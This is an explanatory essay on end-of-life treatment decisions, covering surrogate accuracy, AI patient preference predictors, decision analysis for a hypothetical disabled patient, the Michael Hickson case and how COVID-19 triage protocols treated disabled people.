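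Surrogates' 68% accuracy is better than a coin toss, although *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says they do no better than chance. Always guessing the most common answer is a harder standard to beat. In the Swiss survey, 81.3% of people correctly said whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment without hope of recovery, but a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have done better, since 94.6% of respondents would forgo it. On CPR, 27.3% were wrong about their partner's wishes. Yet more than 80% thought they knew their partner's treatment wishes rather well or very well.

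Surrogates often assume that the patient wants what they themselves want. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study of dementia care in which surrogates' own values seemed to influence their recommendations. In the Japanese survey, living longer was a priority for 51.5% of relatives and 37.2% of patients, while independence in daily life was a priority for 65.1% of relatives and 88.1% of patients.

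Talking beforehand may help, though the evidence is mixed. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues cite research in which earlier discussions did not clearly improve accuracy, but *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs in which such discussions were associated with a 29% increase. The hypothetical patient can at least have her sister present for part of the conversation and say how far her sister may depart from the record.

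### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

A preference predictor is a statistical or AI model that estimates what an incapacitated patient would have chosen. Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first detailed proposal in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and experiences, and about the treatments they would want in various situations. A model would then find which characteristics were associated with which choices, and use a patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that they would want a treatment.

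If 70% of people like the invented patient would want the tube, the predictor would give her a probability of 70%. Doctors who followed it for everyone like her would be wrong about the other 30%. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler suggested that the prediction could inform a discussion, serve as a default that the surrogate can reject, or serve as a stronger default that doctors follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values.

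In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a more personal version. They would further train a language model on the patient's emails, social media posts, health records or answers to hypothetical choices. Doctors and relatives could then question it about her likely wishes. It might, for instance, find an old email in which she said she would never want to live without being able to talk to her family. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that by April 2026 they had not yet completed and tested a detailed prototype.

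In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) were the first to test a machine-learning predictor. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older adults to predict whether each person would want CPR. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in health records, and the third added more personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

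The data on Swiss couples came from the same survey, and 63.3% of the people in those couples wanted CPR. If the proportion was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, about seven percentage points less often than the best model. The lead over partners may also depend on how the researchers counted partners who said they had no idea. The test covered only CPR, so it does not show how well the models would predict a wish for ventilation.

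Outside medicine, the evidence for personalisation is discouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies. They scored accuracy by how close each prediction was to the real answer, with 1 as a perfect match. The model scored 0.748 with all the answers, 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. The full set of answers helped the model tell people apart, but the correlation between predicted and real answers was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone.

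Earp and colleagues cite a more encouraging study, in which models built from interviews predicted people's answers with about 85% accuracy. Peng and colleagues explain that this figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. They add that the figure is hard to judge without knowing how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. None of these studies trained a model on a patient's own writing, as Earp and colleagues propose, so their idea remains largely untested.

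Researchers can compare predictions with what people say about hypothetical illnesses, but they cannot check a prediction about an unconscious patient by asking her. If she recovers, they can ask, but the illness may have changed her views. Earp and colleagues reply that every method has this problem, including asking the family, so it makes sense to ask which method does best on the tests available.

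### Objections to predictors

The most basic objection is that a prediction is not consent. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who regard an advance directive as an act and not merely as evidence of what the patient wants. When the invented patient refuses permanent ventilation, she makes a decision, whereas a model that correctly predicts her refusal only provides information about her. Earp and colleagues accept that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences, but they reply that predictors are for cases in which the patient left no decision and a surrogate would also have to guess.

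Ballantyne and Style propose that the predictor draft a directive while the patient still has capacity, so that she can correct and approve it. The directive would then be her decision rather than a prediction. This answers much of the objection, although the ACPAgent workshops suggest that some people would approve a draft that differs from what they would have written themselves.

Another objection is that a predictor still relies on group data. The invented patient's doctors would reject the public's 0.40 as a measure of her life, then consult a model based on other people's answers. The model does differ in that it estimates her choice, not the value of her life. But if most of the people surveyed have never lived with a disability, the model may reproduce their mistakes about what such a life is like. A predictor for her should therefore be trained on answers from people who use ventilators.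 Personal data might also help, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a model given hundreds of facts about someone can still predict little better than it would from demographics.

Some patients also have less personal data than others. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, warns that medical records often leave out the preferences of marginalised patients. Someone who has never been able to write or speak may have left almost nothing to train a model on. Ahmad expects a model built on one patient's own data to represent that patient better than a population model, but this helps only if the data exist. Ahmad also notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust and cultural differences. A model trained on those orders could therefore treat the effects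 of mistrust as a preference.

Ahmad argues that developers should penalise some errors more than others, because wrongly predicting that a patient would refuse resuscitation can cost her life. Suppose wrongly withholding it is nine times as bad as wrongly attempting it, and *p* is the probability that she would refuse. Withholding is then justified only if

*p* > 9 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.90

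We can't tell from an overall accuracy of 70.6% how often a model could reach that level of confidence, or whether the confidence would be justified. Choosing nine is also a value judgement, and Ms B, whose hospital kept her alive against her will, might have chosen a much lower number.

In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of predictors, but surrogates wanted to control how they were used. Some feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care. A hospital can reduce this risk by keeping costs and bed numbers out of the predictor and by letting the surrogate see and challenge the reasons for its prediction.

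### Whose word comes first

Despite these disagreements, Funer and Hempeler and Earp and colleagues accept broadly the same order of authority.

1. The patient's own decision, if she has capacity to make it.
2. Wishes that she expressed earlier and that cover this situation, in a directive or a recorded conversation.
3. What she would probably have chosen, which her surrogate works out from her values, past choices and remarks. A prediction can be one piece of evidence here.
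4. Her best interests, if there is too little evidence of what she would have chosen.

Funer and Hempeler describe best interests in terms of what a reasonable person would prefer in the patient's circumstances. This standard could bring outsiders' low opinion of disability back into the decision, so whoever applies it should ask people who live with similar disabilities.

The second place in the order is disputed when a patient's earlier wishes conflict with how she seems now. For example, someone may have refused all life-prolonging treatment in case of dementia, then develop dementia and appear to enjoy life. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for following the earlier decision because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued for giving more weight to the patient's current interests. Not every tradition puts the patient before her family,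 either. Ahmad points out that in Confucian traditions families often make these decisions together. A patient may also want her family to decide, and the doctor can ask her about this while she has capacity.

People also disagree about whether a predictor should ever overrule a surrogate. Some critics whom Earp and colleagues cite argue that it would first have to be shown to be more accurate than surrogates, and a modest lead on one question about CPR is not enough. The case for using a predictor is stronger when the patient has no surrogate and no record of her wishes. Some authors would even let an algorithm decide in such cases. But such a patient also has nobody to notice when the algorithm is wrong, so a doctor or ethics committee should remain responsible for the decision.

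## Combining prediction and patient values in a treatment decision

The invented patient's doctors now have a forecast and a record of what she would accept. A bed is free, so they do not have to consider anyone else's claim to it. In the example so far, she would almost certainly die without the tube. Suppose her doctors can also offer stronger non-invasive support, keeping her on a mask at higher pressures and making her comfortable if that fails.

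They can also break down the 60% chance of surviving with the tube. Of every ten patients like her, four return to their usual state and two survive with a permanent tracheostomy, an opening in the neck through which a ventilator breathes for them day and night.

| Outcome | Mask only | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Survives in her usual state | 35% | 40% |
| Survives with a permanent tracheostomy | 0% | 20% |
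| Dies | 65% | 40% |

### Probabilities from the model, values from the patient

In decision analysis, a formal method for choosing under uncertainty, the model estimates how likely each outcome is, and the patient rates how good or bad each would be for her, with death counted as 0. For each option, her doctors multiply the probability of each outcome by its rating and add up the results, then compare the totals. If all survivors live equally long, the number of years doesn't affect the comparison.

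The public's weight for her usual state is 0.40. Assume that the public's weight for life with a tracheostomy is −0.30, which is worse than being dead. Then

mask = 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14

tube = 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.20 × (−0.30) = 0.10

The patient gives her usual state 0.90 and life with a tracheostomy 0.60, so for her

mask = 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315

tube = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.48

Another hypothetical woman has the same illness and forecast. She also rates her usual life at 0.90, but she dreads a tracheostomy and rates it at −0.50.

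| Whose weights | Usual state | Tracheostomy | Mask | Tube | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0.14 | 0.10 | Mask |
| The invented patient's | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.315 | 0.48 | Tube |
| The other woman's | 0.90 | −0.50 | 0.315 | 0.26 | Mask |

An advisor that used public weights would recommend the mask to both women. That would be bad advice for the invented patient, and it would suit the other woman only by chance.

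The disagreement about life in a wheelchair, which decided who got the last bed, hardly matters here. If the doctors keep the public's 0.40 for her usual state but use her own 0.60 for a tracheostomy, the tube still wins, by 0.28 to 0.14. If they use her 0.90 and the public's −0.30, the mask wins narrowly, by 0.315 to 0.30. The choice therefore depends mainly on what she thinks of life with a tracheostomy. If *u* is the weight for her usual state and *t* the weight for a tracheostomy, the tube is better when

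0.40*u* + 0.20*t* > 0.35*u*, which means *t* > −*u*/4

With *u* at 0.90, the tube is better as long as *t* is above −0.225. She told her doctor she was unsure about needing a ventilator day and night, so her 0.60 is only a rough figure. But it doesn't need to be precise, because the tube remains better unless she would find that life clearly worse than death. An advisor could use this calculation to decide which question to ask her next.

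### What the arithmetic leaves out

The most serious omission is that patients can change course. The other woman could accept the tube but refuse to stay on a ventilator if she needed one permanently. Her 20% chance of a tracheostomy would then become a 20% chance of dying after a trial of treatment, an outcome valued at 0 instead of −0.50. The tube would score 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, higher than the mask's 0.315, so the advice would reverse again.

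This works only if she can rely on her doctors to stop the ventilator. Ms B asked her hospital to switch hers off and was still on it nearly a year later. The other woman would need to put her refusal in writing before sedation and make sure her surrogate understood it. She might also spend months on the ventilator before anyone knew whether she needed it permanently. She might reasonably decide that raising her chance of going home in her usual state by only five percentage points isn't worth this.

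Her doctors could also try the mask first and intubate her if it failed, but waiting might lower her chance of surviving with the tube. They would need a separate estimate for that plan, because the 35% assumes that nobody intubates her.

The forecasts may also be wrong, and an error matters less for the invented patient than for the other woman. For the invented patient, the mask would be the better option only if survival with it exceeded 53% (0.48/0.90 ≈ 0.53). For the other woman, if stopping later is not an option, the tube becomes better if her chance of returning to her usual state with it is just over 46% rather than 40%. Few models are accurate enough for patients with rare disabilities to rule out an error of that size. Her doctors should tell her that the figures slightly favor the mask, without calling it the right choice.

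Outcomes can also differ in length of life. If survivors lived 15 years in their usual state but only 8 with a tracheostomy, the hypothetical patient's totals would be 4.7 for the mask and 6.4 for the tube, so the tube would still be better for her.

The sums leave out some things that matter to patients. They count both kinds of death as 0, but a patient who dies with a mask on may be able to talk to her family for longer than one who dies under sedation after three weeks in intensive care. They also leave out the weeks of treatment, even for a patient who survives. And they value a 40% chance of a good outcome at exactly 40% of the outcome itself. Weights from a standard gamble already reflect how a patient feels about risk, but weights from a time trade-off don't, so in that case a patient who dreads the worst outcome may sensibly choose the option with the lower total.

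The weight she gives a tracheostomy is also a guess, because she has never lived with one. The calculation is therefore best used as a check on the conversation. If she prefers the mask although her own weights favor the tracheostomy, her doctor can ask why. She may have misunderstood the forecast, or she may care about something nobody has asked her about.

### Refusals, requests and futile treatment

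A competent patient's refusal stands even when the calculation favors treatment, and an advisor should not treat that disagreement as evidence that she lacks capacity. She may also refuse only part of a plan, for example by accepting a breathing tube for three weeks but refusing a tracheostomy. Software that records only "accepts ventilation" or "refuses ventilation" would lose those limits.

Doctors may decline a request for treatment that cannot work, which they call futile. But they also use the word for treatment that has a small chance of working, or that would work but leave the patient in a condition the doctors consider poor. Decision analysis separates the probability that a treatment will work from the value of the result. Doctors have expertise in the first, but a competent patient has the better claim to judge the second. Deciding that a chance is too small to be worth trying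 involves both, because it depends on what the patient would go through for that chance.

In 2015 the American Thoracic Society and four other critical care organisations published a joint statement on such disputes. It reserves "futile" for treatment that cannot achieve its physical purpose, and uses "potentially inappropriate" for treatment that might achieve what the patient wants but to which clinicians have ethical objections. According to Guideline Central's summary of the statement, *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units*, these cases need a procedure because there are generally no clear rules about who is right, and the patients are often incapacitated and have little choice of doctor.

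The procedure has seven steps. Clinicians bring in expert consultants early, explain the process to the family, get a second medical opinion and ask a hospital committee to review the case. The family can then look for another hospital willing to give the treatment and can appeal to someone outside the hospital. Clinicians act on the decision only in the last step. According to *Is ICU Treatment Inappropriate*, an article on the guidance, the committee should be multidisciplinary and the consultants may include ethicists. The procedure gives the family time and a hearing. But a committee of the hospital's own staff may share the attitudes that caused the dispute, so at least one member should know from experience what life with the patient's disability is like.

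The statement gave examples of potentially inappropriate treatment but did not clearly define it. *Defining Futile and Potentially Inappropriate Interventions* (Kon, Birriel and Rincon, 2016) helped to supply a definition. Intensive care is generally inappropriate if the patient is not reasonably expected to survive outside acute care, or is not reasonably expected to recover enough brain function to perceive the benefits of treatment. The invented patient meets neither condition, because even with a tracheostomy she could live at home and enjoy her friends' company. A family that values life whether or not the patient is aware of it would reject the condition about brain function, so the definition narrows disputes without ending them.

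The evidence that such procedures help is thin. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines on Adult End-of-Life Care in the ICU* suggest that hospitals adopt policies for these conflicts, but rate the certainty of the evidence as low. A hospital can still make its reasons easier to challenge by requiring staff, and any advisor they use, to replace the word "futile" with a specific claim that a second doctor can check, such as "She has less than a 1% chance of leaving hospital."

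### The death of Michael Hickson

In one Texas case, the two sides still disagree about whether doctors were judging probability or the value of a disabled man's life. Michael Hickson, a 46-year-old father of five, was quadriplegic and had a brain injury after a cardiac arrest in 2017. In June 2020 he went into St. David's South Austin Medical Center with pneumonia, a urinary tract infection, sepsis and suspected COVID-19. Doctors ended treatment aimed at his recovery and moved him to hospice care, and he died on June 11.

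The family's account appears in *Hickson v. St. David's Healthcare Partnership* (2026), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. At this stage of the case, the judges had to assume that the family's allegations were true. The family alleges that a score calculated when the patient arrived gave him a 70% chance of survival, and that he had recovered from a similar illness three months earlier. They say that one doctor called comfort care "kind" because of his poor quality of life, and that doctors stopped his antibiotics, food and fluids. They also say that his condition improved three days later and that an ethics consultant, a nurse and one of his doctors questioned whether he still belonged in hospice, but that the hospital never resumed life-sustaining treatment.

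His wife, Melissa Hickson, recorded a conversation with one of the doctors. WHYY's *One man’s COVID-19 death raises the worst fears of many people*, a reprint of a report by the US radio network NPR, quotes the doctor as saying of her husband's quality of life that "he doesn't have much of one". She asked whether he meant because her husband was paralysed with a brain injury, and he replied, "Correct." Later he gave a different reason, that her husband was too weak to survive intubation. She agreed that she didn't want him intubated, but asked for other treatment, including the antiviral drug remdesivir.

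The hospital maintains that the decision was medical. In The Austin Chronicle's *The case of Michael Hickson highlights legal and ethical issues* (2020), the hospital's chief medical officer, Devry Anderson, says, "It wasn't medically possible to save him." Anderson told NPR that Hickson had pneumonia in both lungs and failing organs, that the hospital was not short of capacity, and that the doctor on the recording had misused the term "quality of life". In St. David's Healthcare Partnership's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026), the hospital says that Hickson's physicians judged further treatment futile and that his court-appointed guardian consented.

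We cannot settle the matter with the 70% figure, which came from a Modified Early Warning Score. Such scores add up points for vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate, and hospitals use them mainly to spot patients who are getting worse. A score from his arrival is also a poor guide to his chances several days later, after he had inhaled fluid into his lungs and developed a high fever. If his organs were failing, the hospital may have been right that he would die. But the doctor on the recording never mentioned sepsis or organ failure. When Melissa Hickson asked why treatment was ending, he spoke first about the value of her husband's life and contrasted him with COVID-19 patients who had recovered and were "walking and talking".

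That contrast could be a clumsy way of saying that paralysed patients are less likely to survive, or could mean that their survival matters less. One way to tell is to ask whether the doctor would have given the same advice to a patient who could walk and talk but had the same chance of survival. Devan Stahl, an ethicist who listened to the recording but did not know all the medical details, told NPR that whether a treatment works "has nothing to do with a patient's quality of life".

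The safeguards for disputes might not have helped, because they apply when a hospital and a surrogate disagree. Hickson's legal surrogate was an agency that a court had appointed while his relatives contested the guardianship, and the hospital says the agency agreed with the plan. His wife objected but had no authority to decide. She says nobody asked him what he wanted, though according to the family's complaint he could answer yes-or-no questions by moving his head. He may not have had the capacity to make this decision, but his answer would still have been evidence of his wishes.

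No court has yet decided what happened. In February 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit allowed the family's disability discrimination claims to proceed, and in September the hospital asked the Supreme Court for more time to seek review.

### Using a prediction to start a conversation

A hospital can also use a prediction much earlier, to remind doctors to ask patients what they want. A more accurate forecast may not be enough to prompt that conversation. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), 51 US oncologists estimated how long three fictional lung cancer patients would live, then estimated again after seeing a forecast from a hypothetical algorithm. The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to about 76%, but the oncologists were hardly any more likely to recommend palliative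 care, which focuses on comfort and support, or a discussion of future treatment.

The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the algorithm's forecasts around the same figures they used to score the answers. The comparison between formats is more useful. Oncologists who saw a range of months improved, but those who learned only how a patient compared with their other patients did not. An advisor should therefore give the invented patient's doctors the 60% figure, not just label her "high risk".

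In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (2020), Manz, Parikh and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania report a randomised trial that combined predictions with reminders. It included nine cancer clinics, 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients. An algorithm used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every week, clinicians received an email comparing how many serious-illness conversations they and their colleagues had held. These conversations are structured talks about what patients understand of their illness and what matters to them. The email also linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician got a text reminder unless they had opted out.

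Every four weeks, two more groups of clinics began using the system, in random order. This let the researchers compare clinics that had started with those still waiting, and each clinic with its own earlier record. Clinicians documented a conversation at 3.6% of visits by high-risk patients without the system and at 15.2% with it. The rate for all patients rose from 1.3% to 4.6%.

Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the increase lasted. In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, they followed the clinics for 40 weeks, covering 20,506 patients. The conversation rate among high-risk patients was 3.4% without the system and 13.5% with it. Conversations also became more common with patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had become used to thinking about prognosis.

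The trial tested the predictions, emails and texts together, so it cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the messages. In *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* (Relias Media), Parikh said that a small number of enthusiastic physicians accounted for most of the increase. Adding more reminders had little further effect. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) reports a new trial of 4,450 high-risk patients that kept the text messages for everyone. Comparing clinicians with their peers and sending patients a short questionnaire together raised the share of patients with a documented conversation within six months from 11.2% to 14.1%, but neither measure worked on its own.

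### Does the prompt push toward less treatment?

In the 40-week analysis, 10.4% of patients who died without the system in place had received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 7.5% of those who died with it in place. Manz and colleagues present this as a reduction in low-value care. Patients may have learned how ill they were and chosen to stop, or doctors who saw the prediction may have talked them out of treatment. The trial did not record what patients wanted or their quality of life, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

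The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw percentages correspond to 30% lower odds of late chemotherapy, but Manz and colleagues estimated 75% lower odds after adjusting for clinic and time period. The result therefore depends heavily on the adjustment, and only 24 patients in the comparison group had received late chemotherapy. Among the high-risk patients, whom the reminders targeted, the rate fell from 8.3% to 7.2%, which could be due to chance. Use of intensive care, deaths in hospital and enrolment in hospice did not change, so if the system was pushing patients away from treatment, it did not do so for every kind of care.

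*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, a randomised trial in Tennessee, tested a more forceful system and found a larger effect. An algorithm selected patients with advanced cancer for palliative care, and the referral went ahead by default. CancerNetwork's *Intervention Increases Palliative Cancer Care Consultations, Lowers EOL Care* reports that completed palliative care visits rose from 8.3% to 43.9%, while cancer drug treatment near the end of life fell from 16.1% to 6.5%. Patients' quality of life did not change, nor did how heard and understood they felt. This is some reassurance that the system did no obvious harm, but if the referrals had greatly improved how well doctors understood their patients, more patients might have felt heard.

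Not every patient wants less treatment. In the trial by Takvorian and colleagues, 62.1% of the 1,166 patients who answered the questionnaire said they would go through "everything" to potentially live longer. They may still not want chemotherapy in their last two weeks, when it is unlikely to extend their lives. But a hospital that counts every reduction in treatment as a success could overlook patients who gave up treatment they wanted. The hospital may also save money when patients decline treatment, which is a reason for someone outside the finance department to judge the results.

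Clinicians can also read too much into a flag. By the end of the 40-week study, 35.2% of the patients the algorithm classed as high risk had died, so a doctor who took the flag to mean "dying" would have been wrong about most of them. *Recognising dying*, an article on AI in end-of-life care, describes a hypothetical prompt on a patient's record that reads, "Could they be dying?" That may help staff notice when a patient is in the last days of life, but it would be a bad way to start a conversation with the invented patient. An algorithm might flag her for years because of her wheelchair and night-time ventilator, and many doctors already expect a disabled person's life to be worse than that person finds it.

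A more neutral prompt would be "Has anyone recently discussed with her what she would accept and what she would refuse?" Her doctor could then learn, months before the pneumonia, that she would want the tube. The hospital could check whether these conversations steer patients by recording what patients wanted before and after them, and whether they received it. It should count the patients who asked for more treatment as carefully as those who asked for less.

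## How triage protocols were written and changed during COVID-19

The hypothetical patient's doctors can try to give her the treatment she wants while a bed is free. In March 2020, hospitals in many countries expected to run out of intensive care beds within weeks. Officials turned to rationing plans from earlier influenza scares or wrote new ones in days. Several of these plans could have given her the lowest priority for a bed, or excluded her entirely, before anyone estimated her chance of survival.

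Disabled people and their lawyers objected, and officials soon dropped some of the worst rules. It is harder to find out how many patients those rules affected, because some plans were official policy while others were only drafts, and there is much weaker evidence of what doctors did at the bedside than of what officials wrote.

### Exclusion lists in US state plans

Many of the plans derived from the same earlier system. Summers and Suntharalingam recount that after outbreaks of avian influenza in 2004, a Canadian expert group began work on a triage system for intensive care. It combined SOFA, the organ-failure score, with criteria for including and excluding patients. The group's published version excluded people with severe cognitive impairment and people with advanced, untreatable neuromuscular disease, among others. Several US states then put similar exclusion lists into their own plans.

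An exclusion list rules out some patients before anyone considers their chance of survival. The hypothetical patient has muscular dystrophy, which is a neuromuscular disease, so if a triage officer decided that it was "advanced", she would be excluded despite her 60% chance of survival.

Alabama's 2010 plan allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disability or moderate to severe dementia. On 24 March 2020 the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, a national organisation for people with intellectual disabilities, complained to the Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the federal agency that enforces civil rights law in health care. Four days later OCR issued a bulletin warning that civil rights law still applied in an emergency. On 8 April it announced that Alabama had agreed to take the plan off its websites and to keep similar exclusions and age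 cut-offs out of future plans.

Alabama had already written new guidelines without these exclusions in February 2020. But the old plan was still online, and a doctor who found it could not easily tell that it was out of date. An AI advisor could also rely on a withdrawn plan, because a language model can learn from one in training or retrieve one in a search.

The exclusions were in Alabama's own document, which is strong evidence that the state adopted them. The complaint concerned what hospitals might do under the plan, so it is not evidence that any hospital refused someone a ventilator because of the plan.

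### Rules that looked neutral

OCR announced a second resolution on 16 April, with Pennsylvania, which had removed a list of conditions that automatically lowered a patient's priority. Later complaints concerned rules that named no disability but still disadvantaged disabled people. Resolutions with Tennessee in June 2020 and Utah in August changed such rules.

| Earlier rule or practice | Change | What it could mean for the invented patient |
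|---|---|---|
| Hospitals could exclude people with certain conditions | Doctors assess each patient individually, using medical evidence | Muscular dystrophy alone no longer rules her out |
| Long-term life expectancy could affect priority | Only survival in the near term counts | A shorter life expectancy doesn't move her back |
| Patients who needed more care, or needed it for longer, could lose priority | Extra need that results from age or disability doesn't count | She keeps her place even if her weak muscles mean more weeks on the ventilator |
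| Hospitals used SOFA without adjustment | Hospitals make reasonable modifications for disability | Points for breathing support that she uses when well should not count |
| Hospitals might reallocate a patient's own ventilator | A ventilator that a patient brings from home stays with her | She doesn't risk losing her machine by coming to hospital |
| Staff might press patients to accept limits on treatment | Staff must not steer patients toward refusing life support | A conversation about her wishes doesn't become a way to free a bed |

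The rule about patients' own ventilators addressed the fear that hospitals could take them away. New York's 2015 guidelines applied the same triage to long-term ventilator users as to everyone else once they entered an acute hospital, so someone who came in with pneumonia could in principle lose the ventilator she arrived with. Even if no hospital ever did this, the possibility could frighten people into staying at home until they were too ill to save.

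The changes also left practical problems. Hospitals had to work out for themselves how to adjust SOFA, which is difficult if nobody has recorded what a patient scores when she is well. "Near term" can mean anything from leaving hospital alive to surviving a year. Ignoring the extra weeks a disabled patient needs on a ventilator may mean that fewer people get one during a long shortage, a drawback that removing a list of diagnoses does not have.

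Similar revisions followed in North Carolina, parts of Texas and Arizona in 2021. All of these agreements changed written protocols, which a hospital might or might not follow. Many hospitals also wrote their own policies. Antommaria, Gibb and colleagues (2020), in *Ventilator Triage Policies During the COVID-19 Pandemic at U.S. Hospitals*, surveyed hospitals associated with directors of bioethics programmes early in the pandemic and found that more than half had no ventilator policy. They analysed 26 different policies from the others. Expected benefit was a criterion in 25 of them and 20 used a version of SOFA, but only seven (26.9%) stated that disability should not decide who gets a ventilator.

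The other 19 policies did not necessarily discriminate, and a hospital can include the statement in its policy and still use a score that counts wheelchair use as frailty. The hospitals also had links to professional ethicists, so they were probably better prepared than most. The survey is good evidence of some hospitals' written policies in spring 2020, but it does not show how they treated patients.

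A few states activated crisis standards of care, including Arizona in June 2020 and Idaho in September 2021. This mainly lets hospitals spread their staff more thinly and treat patients in improvised spaces. It also allows them to ration ventilators, but it is not evidence that they did.

### NICE and the frailty scale

In England, the first dispute was about the Clinical Frailty Scale. NICE issued a decision-making algorithm for critical care on 20 March 2020, as part of a guideline it had produced very quickly. Representatives of people with stable learning disabilities gave notice of a legal challenge, and NICE amended the algorithm. Summers and Suntharalingam date the amendment to 22 March, but NICE's announcement of it is dated 25 March. Under the amended guideline, clinicians were not to use the scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities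 or autism. For everyone else, it was to be one part of a wider assessment.

The correction protects the invented patient because she is 45. If she were 70, it would be less clear whether she was protected, because muscular dystrophy usually gets slowly worse and a clinician might not regard it as a "stable" disability. A safer rule would be based on why a patient needs help instead of whether her condition is stable.

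The algorithm was official guidance, unlike the drafts that followed, and doctors outside England could reasonably have relied on it too. The first version was in force for only a few days and, according to Summers and Suntharalingam, is no longer available. Nobody knows how many decisions it affected. It may have affected some, because a hospital that copied it into its own paperwork on the first day would have had to notice the correction and copy that too.

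### The UK decision tool

On 21 March, the day after NICE's algorithm appeared, the Department of Health and Social Care convened a separate group to plan in case every intensive care bed in the country filled up. Its three members were Suntharalingam, the health lawyer Jonathan Montgomery and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a professor of general practice. They worked for about a week.

The group based its proposal on CRITCON, a scale from 0 to 4 that intensive care staff use to report how much strain their unit is under. UK clinicians, again including Suntharalingam, had developed CRITCON during the 2009 influenza pandemic, when a proposal for SOFA-based triage failed to win support. It follows the principle that "no one triages until everyone triages", and is meant to get hospitals to share patients before any of them has to ration care.

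Under the 2020 draft, doctors would make decisions in the usual way as long as any accessible unit in the country had capacity. They could start ranking patients only when the government or the NHS had declared a national emergency and hospitals had no possible transfers left. Doctors would then rank patients competing for the same bed by how likely they were to survive and benefit. The group's brief did not cover turning patients away to keep beds free for others, or taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

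Respiratory and intensive care doctors drafted a decision tool to help rank patients. Stephen Powis, NHS England's medical director, later gave evidence about it to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The tool gave points for age, frailty and underlying conditions, according to the BBC's *Covid inquiry told top NHS doctor was terrified*. The Independent reports that people under 50 got no points for age, while 80-year-olds started with six. In a leaked version that the Financial Times reported on in April 2020, the frailty level was added directly to the points for age, and a total above eight indicated care on an ordinary ward.

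The invented patient, who is 45 and has a 60% chance of survival, would get no points for age but six or seven for frailty. One or two conditions such as lung disease could then take her total above eight. The tool would have scored the help she has needed for years much as it scored being 80.

The drafters consulted the government's ethics advisers and organisations for older and disabled people, and revised the draft. They replaced the points with written criteria and changed how doctors would assess frailty, so as not to disadvantage people with physical or learning disabilities, autism, sensory loss or mental illness. They also removed the frailty scale's drawings, which they thought could be demeaning. On 28 March, officials told Montgomery that they no longer expected to run out of critical care beds and would not issue guidance.

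Somebody then passed an early version to the press without the framework that limited its use. Summers and Suntharalingam stress that the drafters had already abandoned the points system by then. That is a participant's account, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the *Covid-19 Decision Support Tool* is listed as undated, so there is no date to confirm which stage of drafting it came from. There is good evidence that the scoring tool existed and that the government never adopted it, but no comparable evidence about whether any doctors used the leaked version, and informal use would leave little trace.

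The Intensive Care Society, a professional body, published the finished framework in April 2020. The Royal College of Physicians endorsed it. The General Medical Council and the British Medical Association (BMA) were among those that declined, although the BMA wanted the government to publish essentially the same document. Some advocates for disabled people took the government to court, unsuccessfully, for not publishing guidance. They feared that without rules, doctors would ration care unfairly and unobserved.

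Summers and Suntharalingam share that fear, and argue that triage is more likely to start too early, under local pressure, if nobody has publicly agreed when it may start. A published framework could also make doctors more willing to ration care, a risk the drafters considered before publishing. But the public saw the tool anyway, and because it had been kept secret, they first saw the points without the conditions that were supposed to restrict them.

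### Ontario's two protocols

Ontario's first protocol, dated 28 March 2020, reached hospitals as a draft. Under it, patients would need a higher predicted chance of survival to get intensive care as a shortage worsened. The draft used the Clinical Frailty Scale and singled out certain conditions, including some neurodegenerative diseases. In April, ARCH Disability Law Centre, a legal clinic for disabled people, organised an open letter opposing the draft, and more than 200 organisations supported the letter. The province withdrew the draft in October.

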